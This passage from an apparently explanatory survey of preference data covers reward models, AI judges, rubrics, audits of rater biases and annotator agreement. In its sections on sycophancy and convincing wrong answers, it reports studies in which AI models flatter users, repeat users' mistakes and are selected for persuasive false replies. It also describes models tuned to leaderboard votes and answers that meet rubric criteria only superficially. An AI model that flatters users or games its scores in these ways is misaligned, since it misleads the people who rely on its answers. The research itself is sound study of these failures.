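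Because of the correlations, Xu and colleagues used only the helpfulness score in a later stage of training, where a judge scored the model's answers as the model produced them. On three tests of whether a judge picks the better answer, the four aspects scored within about two points of each other. But on the part of RM-Bench that tests whether a judge can look past an attractive style, the judge picked the better answer 80% of the time when asked about truthfulness and only 68% when asked about helpfulness. The newer judge they chose for the later training stage reached 81% on the same part using helpfulness alone.

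### Objections to AI judges

A reward model trained on an AI judge's labels learns the judge's mistakes. Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but systematic ones don't. If the judge always rates 85 °C as plausible, a larger dataset only reinforces that mistake in the reward model.

AI judges may also prefer text like their own. In Apertus's data, Qwen3-235B wrote 21.6% of the chosen answers, compared with about 4% if all 24 models had equal shares. Models from the Qwen family make up half the pool and wrote 76% of the chosen answers. Some of them are among the strongest in the pool, so a fair judge would also have picked them often. Xu and colleagues say they can't rule out self-preference. Rescoring a few thousand answers with a judge from another family would be an inexpensive way to check. UltraFeedback has the same weakness, because GPT-4 was both the judge and one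 of the 17 models.

The main argument for using AI judges is cost. Apertus needed about 25 million ratings. At one minute each, human raters would have needed more than 400,000 hours, or about 200 years of full-time work for one person.

AI judges also agree fairly well with people, at least on ordinary chat. Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, so guessing would give 33% agreement. Two students agreed 56% of the time on average. GPT-4 agreed with a student 60% of the time, and with the majority of the three 69% of the time. It did worse on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and code. An expert worked out the correct answers to those tasks, and the students' votes matched them more closely than GPT-4's did. Only a quarter of the 400 pairs came from UltraFeedback itself, so these figures measure the judge more than the dataset.

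AI labels can also beat poorly supervised crowdwork. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback predicted WebGPT's human labels 65.1% of the time, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier open model. Cui and colleagues then added HH-RLHF's helpfulness data, OpenAI's summary comparisons and SHP's Reddit votes to the training data. Accuracy rose by 4 to 7 points on those three datasets but by only 0.1 points on WebGPT. The model seems to have learned from the extra labels mostly what the annotators and voters in those datasets liked.

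That comparison is suggestive, but the rival reward models were built on different and mostly smaller language models. Matching HH-RLHF's workers also isn't much of an achievement, because they were loosely supervised. None of this shows that an AI judge is better than trained annotators who have time to check facts.

Xu and colleagues also report that training on AI preferences raised Apertus's average score on a broad set of tests from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model, and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger. No person labelled any of the pairs. The gains show that proxy labels can be useful, but not that they record what people would prefer.

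### Dividing the pairs between people and AI

A team with a limited budget can have people label some pairs and an AI judge label the rest. In 2024, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities built MultiPref to find out which pairs most need a human label. It has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by two ordinary crowdworkers, two people with relevant expertise, and GPT-4.

Because every pair had both kinds of label, the researchers could assemble many versions of the dataset, each with human labels on some pairs and AI labels on the rest. They trained reward models on these versions and used the scores to build a separate model that predicts how good a reward model will be from the kinds of prompts that have human labels. This let them search for a promising mixture without training a reward model on every candidate.

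The best mixtures of human and AI labels beat either alone by 7% to 13% on RewardBench. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns, possibly because AI judges handle easy prompts well enough and people also struggle with the hardest ones.

These hybrid labels are promising, but "better" here means a higher score on RewardBench, so faults in that test can affect the method too. A new team would also need some pairs with both kinds of label to check that the pattern holds for its own prompts. A mixed dataset should record the source of each label so that people can later separate the direct judgements from the proxies.

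### Who writes the criteria and who applies them

People and models can also share the work of producing a single label. One can write a rubric and the other can apply it. A rubric is a written list of criteria for checking or scoring a response, often with a separate list for each prompt.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected criteria from members of the public for OpenAI. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had legal annotators write criteria for Chinese legal tasks. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write its criteria.

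| Dataset | Who writes the criteria | Who applies them | What people check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | The public, who also rate some ready-made criteria | Not stated | Whether scores match people's rankings, on 140 prompts |
| LegalRewardBench | Legal annotators | Fixed rules where possible, otherwise a model | Every pair |
| OpenRubrics | A model | A model | Nothing new |

For **CoVal**, about 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw up to 20 prompts on contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. They ranked four responses to each, rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. Language models helped remove unusable entries, leaving 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

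The full version multiplies each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 8 has a weight of 16, while one that only its author rated, also at 8, has a weight of 8. Some criteria contradict each other, as when one participant wanted no religious commentary on the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal and another wanted the Islamic context. A shorter core version keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

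In a follow-up with 982 people and new responses, the response with the higher score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, and the scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. That is decent for questions on which people disagree. However, the test is somewhat artificial because one of the three responses to each prompt had been rewritten to satisfy more of the criteria.

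CoVal's main advantage is that a developer can see what produced a score. In one example, a parent wanted help talking to a child about being gay. The response from one version of GPT-5 met two of the four core criteria, and the response from another met all four. One criterion was to encourage the parent to express unconditional love. A developer who thinks this isn't the model's role can delete that criterion and rescore the responses. The scores become two out of three and three out of three, so the ranking stays the same. An ordinary preference label doesn't allow this kind of check.

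**LegalRewardBench** is a set of 1,331 pairs for testing reward models. Legal annotators wrote each rubric from a reference answer, the task's requirements and legal knowledge. Rules or a model then scored responses from about 30 models. Huang and colleagues paired responses with clearly different scores. A person checked each pair against the rubric, and the pair stayed in the set only if that person agreed with the automatic choice.

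In a blind check of 5% of the pairs, two people agreed with each other about 79% of the time, and people agreed with the automatic label about 80% of the time. The final labels are much closer to direct judgements than UltraFeedback's, because a person has confirmed every winner. But the dataset leaves out pairs on which the person and the model disagreed, and some of those were probably the most interesting. The person also used the same rubric as the model, so a gap in the rubric could make both their labels wrong.

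**OpenRubrics.** OpenRubrics reverses the order and starts with the preference labels. A model receives a prompt with the preferred and rejected answers, and writes a rubric of criteria that would explain the preference. Some criteria are hard rules, such as a word limit in the prompt, and others are broader principles, such as sound reasoning. The same model then judges the pair using the rubric, and Liu and colleagues keep the rubric only if the judgment matches the original label.

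They describe this as checking the rubric against human preferences, but many of the labels come from models. For UltraFeedback, the preferred answer is the one GPT-4 scored highest, and for the science and medical data, other reward models picked it. The filter removes rubrics that contradict the label, even when the label is wrong. If GPT-4 had preferred the wrong Everest answer, for example, a rubric that rewarded practical cooking advice would pass the filter, and one that put accuracy first would probably fail.

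The resulting reward model still averaged 70.1% across a range of tests, compared with 61.7% for the best earlier model of similar size. Much of the gain came from tests of precise instruction-following, which suit explicit rules. On HelpSteer3's human labels, the lead was only 1.8 points.

### How a missing criterion turns a score into a proxy

CoVal's core rubric on basic income has four criteria, paraphrased here: a response should cite evidence from real trials and studies, cover the arguments on both sides, avoid implying that poor people are lazy, and discuss the effect on people's incentive to work. A response's score is the share of criteria it meets.

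Take an invented response that meets all four but claims that Finland's trial of 2017–2018 doubled employment among the people who took part. The real effect was small. A second response reports the trial correctly but never mentions incentives:

| Criterion | Response with the false claim | Accurate response |
|---|---|---|
| Cites trials and studies | 1 | 1 |
| Covers both sides | 1 | 1 |
| Doesn't imply poor people are lazy | 1 | 1 |
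| Discusses incentives to work | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | **4/4** | **3/4** |

The false response scores higher even if a careful person applies the rubric as written, because no criterion covers whether the figures are correct. The score directly measures whether a response covers the listed points, which is a proxy for whether it is a good answer.

Adding "the evidence is accurate" as a fifth criterion gives both responses 4/5, because a false claim loses no more points than an omission. If accuracy counts double, the false response gets 4/6 and the accurate one 5/6. The ranking therefore depends on the weights as well as the criteria, and counting every criterion equally is also a choice of weights.

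Some projects deal with this by listing faults. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), people with a strong technical background wrote 20 to 43 weighted criteria for each of 101 research questions, including negative ones for likely factual errors and digressions. This works for errors that the writers can predict. The human-written rubrics in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) average 10.4 criteria for general prompts and 18.0 for expert ones. They are meant to cover everything relevant without overlapping, which is a sensible aim, but no one can list every way an answer might go wrong.

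Longer rubrics have their own drawbacks. *RubricHub* (2026) contains about 110,000 automatically generated rubrics, with over 30 criteria on average for writing and medical prompts. Even strong models score only about 0.6, which the paper treats as a sign that the criteria are challenging, but it could also mean that many are unnecessary. Hitzig and colleagues warn that meeting every item on a long list may require an overly long answer, and that training on such scores could encourage responses that meet the criteria only superficially. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) instructs the model that writes its criteria not to demand extra length or detail, and to make sure that a concise answer can meet them all.

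An easy way to find and fix a gap in a rubric is to write a bad response that gets full marks, like the one about Finland, and then add the criterion that would have penalized it.

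## Finding what raters reward without being asked

Annotators often reward things that no instruction mentions. In OpenAI's first summarization project, for instance, they rewarded copied sentences. Unlike a score given with a rubric, a human choice doesn't show what it depends on, but an auditor can look for such habits in almost any preference dataset without contacting the annotators.

### How an audit works

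1. List traits that might affect the choice, such as length, politeness or agreement with the user.
2. For each pair, mark which response shows each trait more, or mark them as level. A program can count words, but most projects use an AI judge for traits like politeness.
3. Fit a model that predicts the human choice from these marks.
4. Compare the traits' effects, holding the other traits fixed each time.

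The model in step 3 is usually Bradley–Terry, with a weighted sum of traits in place of the difference in reward:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + …))

Each t is 1 if A shows the trait more, −1 if B does, and 0 if both show it equally. Fitting the model means finding the weights, w, that best account for the choices.

Here are 1,000 invented pairs in which one response is always longer and one is always more accurate:

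| | Pairs | Longer response won |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response is more accurate | 800 | 600 (75%) |
| Shorter response is more accurate | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 680 (68%) |

Longer responses win 68% of the time, but they are also usually more accurate. The model's best-fitting weights are 0.35 for length and 0.75 for accuracy. When two responses are equally accurate, the model gives the longer one a 59% chance of winning, so about half of the apparent preference for length is a preference for accuracy.

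This only works because the shorter response is sometimes the more accurate one. If longer responses were always more accurate, no statistical method could separate the effects of length and accuracy. The result also depends on who rated accuracy, because a judge who is impressed by long answers may rate them as more accurate. The estimated effect of accuracy would then include some of the effect of length.

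Step 1 is probably the hardest, because an audit misses any trait that isn't on the list. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a way to derive readable principles from the labels. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, had GPT-4o explain 18,319 Arena votes, and 21 categories covered more than 89% of the reasons it gave. The most common were clarity (48% of votes), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%). These categories are a good source of ideas for a list, but GPT-4o knew which response had won and could probably have found a respectable reason for any vote.

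### Agreement with the user

In an influential early audit, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) used Claude 2 to help list 24 human-readable traits, then had GPT-4 mark them on 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. A model that used only these marks predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, nearly matching the rate of about 72% for Anthropic's own 52-billion-parameter preference model, which read the full text.

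No single trait changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences consistently had one of the largest effects, though an authoritative tone sometimes had a larger one. Being truthful also made a response more likely to be preferred.

Sharma and colleagues warn about correlated traits. They first separated agreement with views the user stated from agreement with views the user implied, but the two overlapped so much that the individual estimates were unreliable, so they reported a combined effect. They also refitted the model on six subsets of the data, and again with individual traits left out. The general pattern held, but these checks can't rule out the influence of a trait that nobody listed.

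This fits the doubt Lambert mentions about people judging replies to their own prompts, but some of the effect may be ordinary helpfulness rather than flattery. If someone says they like spicy food, a spicy recipe matches their preferences better than a bland one.

### Length, formatting, politeness and refusals

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compares three datasets on 40 traits, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark the responses. It reports a "strength" for each trait, which is the trait's kappa with the human choices multiplied by the share of pairs in which one response shows the trait more. A strength of 0 means the trait doesn't predict which response people choose, and a negative strength means they tend to choose the response that shows it less.

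Each cell below gives the strength, then how often the response with more of the trait won in pairs where the trait applied. The percentages follow from the published kappas.

| Trait | MultiPref | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.34 / 68% | 0.16 / 58% | 0.26 / 64% |
| More structured formatting | 0.23 / 75% | 0.17 / 62% | 0.09 / 73% |
| More polite | 0.14 / 71% | 0.01 / 51% | 0.15 / 63% |
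| More confident | 0.06 / 65% | 0.10 / 62% | 0.10 / 61% |
| More factually correct | 0.07 / 76% | 0.11 / 68% | 0.13 / 76% |
| Refuses to answer | 0.01 / 59% | −0.05 / 13% | −0.05 / 34% |

On Arena, the refusal trait applied to 7% of pairs, and the refusing response won about one in eight of them. Because refusals are rare, the trait's strength is only −0.05, so an auditor who sorted traits by strength alone could easily miss how rarely refusals won.

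On MultiPref, verbosity had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 with expert annotators, 0.37 with non-experts and 0.38 with GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI judges may follow simpler rules of thumb. If so, replacing experts with an AI judge would slightly increase the bias towards length.

Gemini's marks for accuracy are less reliable than its marks for style. When two of the researchers marked 101 Arena pairs, Gemini's marks matched theirs 95% of the time on which response was more verbose, but only 64% of the time on which was more factually correct. Each trait's strength is also measured separately, so some of the effect of formatting could be an effect of length.

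Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, deal with the second problem by holding length fixed. They also let the data supply the list of traits. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns 32 recurring ways in which the two responses in a dataset's pairs differ, without seeing the labels. A language model then describes each difference in words, and another checks the descriptions on new pairs. The researchers left out questions with a right answer, such as mathematics and code, so these effects apply to open-ended requests:

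| Dataset | Trait | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit (SHP) | Informal language or slang | +7 |
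| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |

Formatting affects raters' preferences even when responses are the same length. The two audits also agree that Arena's voters dislike refusals, although they used quite different methods to find the traits. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs and found that many of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, while the winning response often contained unsafe content.

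Some of the datasets reward opposite traits. A flippant joke makes a response more likely to be preferred in the Reddit and Arena data but less likely in HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF's annotators favoured responses that deflected unethical requests, while Arena's voters voted against such responses. Developers often merge datasets like these, and a reward model trained on the combined data may learn an inconsistent mix of their standards.

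Small preferences can also grow in training. Arena's voters choose the more verbose response only about 58% of the time. But when Findeis and colleagues compared the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta customized for Arena with the public one, the customized version was more verbose in nearly every pair (a strength of 0.97). It was also far more enthusiastic (0.95), even though enthusiasm had a strength of only 0.03 among Arena's voters.

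### Convincing wrong answers

Annotators' liking for confidence is a problem when the confident answer is wrong. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 misconceptions. In each prompt, a user stated one and asked for a comment. One reply corrected the user and explained why. Another agreed with the user. To make that reply as convincing as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a preference model scored highest.

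Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers weren't the user in the conversation, so the reply wasn't flattering them. They presumably picked false answers because they found them convincing, and telling annotators to ignore flattery wouldn't fix that.

The preference model used to train Claude 2 made a similar error, preferring the convincing false reply to a bare correction 95% of the time. It did this much less often when the correction included an explanation, but it still preferred the false reply 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

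Optimizing for this preference model's scores therefore doesn't reliably produce true answers. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 replies to each misconception, and kept the reply that the preference model scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, the selected reply was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. Always selecting a truthful reply when there was one would have reduced this to about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, a truthful reply was available but the preference model scored a sycophantic one higher.

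The evidence from ordinary training is more mixed. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to the user's opinions and repeated the user's mistakes. But when the researchers picked the best of up to 32 replies from a model that hadn't been told to be sycophantic, some kinds of sycophancy fell. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so preference labels can't be the only cause. These experiments also measured the approval of a preference model trained on both human and AI judgements, rather than that of people. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a more direct example of users liking a model that had got worse.

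### Whether models learn the value or the surface trait

Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and all of these doctors happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that learns from these choices could conclude either that the patient wants clear explanations or that the patient wants family doctors, since the choices fit both.

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this ambiguity in *Deep Value Benchmark*. They showed language models a user's past choices, in which a value such as avoiding harm always came with a surface trait such as formal language. They then swapped the traits and asked the models whether the user would pick the option with the same value or the one with the same style.

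Nine models followed the value 30% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing. Showing them 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse. Explicitly telling them to follow the value raised the average to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

This result is worrying, but it doesn't show that models trained on preference data will ignore values. The examples fit both explanations perfectly, so choosing by style isn't really a mistake. In a related test, people predicted the user's choice 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred. The models also did well when told which values the options expressed, so they seem to have trouble working out the value from examples. The models learned from examples in a prompt rather than from training, and none was newer than GPT-4.1.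 A real preference dataset also has many pairs in which the value and the trait don't appear in the same response.

But the same ambiguity occurs in real data. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts, so the annotators were right to mark down advice they hadn't asked for. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalize sustainability in general, even in an answer about how to cut a factory's emissions.

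### When the trait is a fault

If a trait predicts the label, that doesn't necessarily mean anything is wrong. People may choose longer answers because they want more detail, and lists are often easier to read than paragraphs. Preferences also depend on the subject. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that humour mattered to Arena's users in conversations about the arts but hardly at all in those about computer science.

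A useful way to test whether annotators reward a trait is to change only that trait. To test length, a researcher could pad the correct one-sentence answer to the Everest question with three sentences that add nothing. If annotators prefer the padded version, they are rewarding length itself. They are rewarding the explanation rather than the length if they prefer a longer answer only when it explains why the air pressure is lower.

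Even when people want the trait itself, it can be a fault, depending on what the labels are for. Arena's voters apparently wanted the toxic content that other models refused to write, so their votes are bad training data for a developer who wants a harmless assistant. Similarly, agreeing with the user is harmless when they are choosing a paint colour but a fault when they are wrong about a drug dose.

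Matters of pure taste are probably best left alone or tailored to the individual. Community Alignment's annotators strongly preferred lists overall, but an estimated 18% of them preferred paragraphs, and a model that always writes lists would needlessly annoy that minority. Movva and colleagues tried learning each annotator's taste in formatting from up to 16 of that annotator's conversations, which slightly improved predictions of the annotator's other choices. They chose formatting because personalizing it carries little risk, whereas tailoring responses to people's political views could create echo chambers.

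### Three remedies

A team still collecting labels can change the instructions. This is the most direct remedy because the new labels are still human judgements of what the team wants. It seems to have worked for length in OpenAI's book summaries. But it doesn't fix existing labels, and annotators may not follow the new instructions, as happened with fact-checking in HH-RLHF.

A team can rebalance or relabel the pairs in a finished dataset. Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in the Arena pairs where the refusal trait was strongest. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the safe response on 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%. A model trained after 1,000 swaps scored 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other skills. That is a large gain for so few labels, but the model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.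 The swapped labels no longer record what any voter chose, so a released dataset should mark them as changed.

Making the same swaps in Arena's leaderboard changed the ratings of 16 of 30 models by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Rebalancing can also continue during training. When a model trains in several rounds on its own newly generated pairs, the traits that were most popular at the start tend to dominate. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) estimates the original mix of traits and assigns traits to new prompts so that the mix stays the same. This also reduced the drift towards longer answers, although that wasn't a specific aim. However, the method preserves whatever the original labels rewarded, including flattery if they rewarded it.

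The last option is to adjust the reward model. In the invented example above, a short, accurate response has a 60% chance of beating a longer, less accurate one. If the team sets the weight on length to zero, the chance rises to 68%. But if length was a proxy for completeness, which wasn't on the list, the team has also stopped rewarding completeness.

Real reward models are harder to adjust because they process the text as a whole and have no separate weight for length. Oprea and Bâra came close to adding one by making length a separate input, but they did this to predict HH-RLHF's labels better, which means reproducing the annotators' habits more faithfully. Setting the length weight to zero wouldn't entirely remove length's influence either, because the part of the model that processes the text can still detect how long an answer is.

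Sharma and colleagues found an adjustment that needs no new labels or training. Before the preference model scored a reply, they inserted an exchange in which the user asks for the truth above all and the assistant agrees. The model then chose less sycophantic replies. This can only help with errors that the preference model can detect.

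## Testing whether the labels are reliable and valid

Labels are reliable if the same question gets the same answer from another annotator, or from the same annotator later. They are valid if they measure the quality they are supposed to measure. Papers on preference datasets usually report agreement between annotators, which tests only reliability.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It can look impressive when nearly every item has the same label, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa instead:

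κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each annotator gave each answer as often as they actually did, but to items chosen at random.

Suppose Ana and Ben mark 100 responses as safe or unsafe in each of two invented datasets:

| | Both say safe | Both say unsafe | Only Ana says unsafe | Only Ben says unsafe | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
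|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly safe | 91 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 92% | 90.5% | 0.16 |
| Evenly mixed | 46 | 46 | 4 | 4 | 92% | 50% | 0.84 |

In the first dataset, the two annotators agree on 92 of 100 responses. Each marks 95 as safe, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or 0.16. They agree on only one of the nine responses that at least one of them marked unsafe, which should worry anyone who wants to use the "unsafe" labels.

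*PairPref* (2026), a test of when chatbots should use remembered preferences, shows how far percent agreement and kappa can differ. One annotator accepted all 200 pairs of test items and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was 0.

Kappa can be low even when annotators are careful, if most responses deserve similar scores. In *HelpSteer2*, kappa was 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.43 for coherence. Coherence scores averaged 3.64 out of 4, so few responses were incoherent.

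Percent agreement and kappa can also differ widely when answers are fairly balanced. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, but the average kappa was 0.41. It's best to report both figures and how often annotators gave each answer.

### What HelpSteer3's 0.89 measures

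For graded scales, NVIDIA uses a weighted kappa based on the squared gap between two answers:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared gap observed) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

On HelpSteer3's scale from −3 to +3, ratings at opposite extremes are 6 points apart and get a penalty of 36. Ratings of −1 and +1 get a penalty of 4, but so do ratings of −3 and −1, where both annotators prefer the same response. Anyone who plans to train only on which response won should therefore also check how often annotators chose the same winner.

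Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3, ranging from 0.86 for the multilingual subset to 0.90 for code. They calculated it after keeping the three closest answers to each pair and dropping pairs where even those three were far apart. They attribute the agreement to this filtering, strict recruitment, and quality control.

This kind of filter can produce agreement even when annotators choose at random. If five annotators each tossed a coin to choose between A and B, the three closest answers would always match, and kappa would be 1. HelpSteer3's annotators didn't choose at random, and its longer scale weakens the effect, but almost the same filter sharply raised kappa on HelpSteer2-Preference.

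Agreement on the earlier helpfulness ratings in *HelpSteer2* increased, but it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from better annotation and how much from stricter selection. Kappa rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after NVIDIA clarified its guidelines on difficult cases, but in the same period NVIDIA also started keeping only the three ratings closest to each other and removing annotators who often disagreed with others. Dropping disputed items then raised kappa to 0.79. In total, NVIDIA and its contractor excluded about half of all annotations.

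The 0.89 measures how closely the answers that were kept match, so it doesn't show how often two new annotators following HelpSteer3's guidelines would agree. The kappa for the raw answers would be a much better guide.

### Why agreement doesn't establish validity

If three contractors judge the Everest pair without looking anything up, and all pick the longer response because it seems more thorough, they agree perfectly but are all wrong. If one of them instead looks up the boiling point and picks the short, correct response, a filter that removes outliers may discard the only careful judgment.

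In OpenAI's 2019 summarization project, labelers seem to have agreed with each other more often than with the researchers. The 2020 project tracked agreement between labelers and researchers, which is a better test of validity than agreement among labelers, provided the researchers' own judgement is sound.

Adding more annotators doesn't remove a shared bias either. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people to compare ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers. When the researchers repeatedly split the data into random halves, the overall preferences in the two halves matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97. The average result is therefore repeatable, but if most people share a bias, it will appear in both halves.

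### Asking the same person twice

Agreement between annotators also can't show whether each person would give the same answer again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), an October study of assistants that remember their users, tested this directly. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. Ten participants returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices:

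| Original answer | Same side chosen again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The overall rate is low given that the researchers deliberately chose pairs with substantial differences. If a person has an 80% chance of picking the response they favor each time they see a pair, two of their choices will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Two people with identical leanings would also agree only 68% of the time, so some disagreement between annotators may come from each annotator's own inconsistency.

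The sample is small, though. The true overall rate could be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the gap between strong and weak preferences could be due to chance. Weak preferences would plausibly be less stable, and the researchers used only the "much better" pairs to train and test their main model. The scale also had an "about the same" option, so some people who didn't choose the same side again may have chosen a tie rather than the opposite side.

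*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found much greater stability on a different task, in which annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, in reverse order, every rating was within one point of the original, although this is a lenient test on such a short scale. Different annotators agreed only modestly about similarity of meaning, with an alpha of 0.33. People can apparently be consistent in their own ratings while using different ideas of what "similar" means.

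### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether labels reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964, for example, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related. People with no opinion may still answer to be cooperative.

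They divide annotators' responses into four kinds, and applied the scheme to PRISM. They looked for cases where one participant had given scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. They found 44 and judged which kind each one was:

| Kind of response | What it means | Example from PRISM | Cases | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no real preference but answers anyway | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
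| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | The person misread the response or misunderstood the task | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
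| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

They propose four tests to tell these apart: repeat an item later, reword it, change the order, or ask about the same value through different items. Someone with a genuine preference should answer consistently, but someone who always reads "helpful" in their own way will too. Finding that problem requires interviews or a statistical comparison of how different groups use the criteria.

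The 44 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Using the same similarity threshold, the paper reports inconsistency in 19.9% of similar PRISM pairs in one place and 54.9% in another. The higher figure probably includes different replies to the same prompt, which a sensible person might well score differently.

Identical replies may deserve different scores. PRISM participants rated replies side by side, so a plain greeting might score 100 beside a poor reply and 10 beside a better one. The researchers also didn't require the earlier conversation to match, and "How can I help you today?" is a worse reply halfway through a conversation than at the start. Some repeats may have been rated at the same time, because later turns showed two replies from one model, which could be identical.

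The classification is also partly circular. The researchers counted all 18 inconsistencies on generic exchanges, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, but they had reasoned that nobody could plausibly have a stable preference about a greeting.

### Rewording a harmful request

Ghafouri and colleagues ran a second test on data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). The prompts cover the whole range but concentrate on borderline cases. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered the same apart from wording. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points.

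In the most striking case, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. The 0 is hard to defend, but a reader could reasonably see the first request as closer to sabotage, and the average ratings were 80 and 65, respectively. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and in another pair only one of the prompts asks for "detailed steps".

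Also, nobody rated an identical PluriHarms prompt twice, so the 16.7% combines the effect of wording with any rating changes that would have occurred anyway.

### What happens without the inconsistent annotators

The paper's most prominent result is that filtering out inconsistent PluriHarms annotators flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. If so, a safety dataset could change substantially depending on whose labels a developer keeps. But "inconsistent" has an unusual meaning here. The researchers calculated it like this:

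1. Sort the prompts into harm themes, such as privacy or self-harm.
2. Measure how much each person's ratings vary within a theme.
3. Divide by how much that person's ratings vary across random sets of prompts of the same size.

A low ratio counts as consistent, and a ratio near 1 suggests weak or absent preferences. Here is what the method does with four invented prompts on two themes:

| Prompt | Ana's rating | Ben's rating |
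|---|---|---|
| Which household chemicals should I never mix? | 10 | 90 |
| Which household chemicals make a poisonous gas? | 90 | 90 |
| How do I stop apps from tracking me? | 10 | 10 |
| How do I secretly track my ex's phone? | 90 | 10 |

Ana distinguishes harmless requests from dangerous ones, while Ben reacts only to the topic. Ana's ratio is 1.5 and Ben's is 0, so the method would keep Ben and discard Ana. The real calculation required at least five prompts per theme. PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts of varying harm, so some of the measured inconsistency could reflect good judgement.

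The more consistent annotators also rated prompts as more harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements. The scale may contribute to this pattern, since an annotator who rates nearly everything in a severe theme close to 100 has little room to vary.

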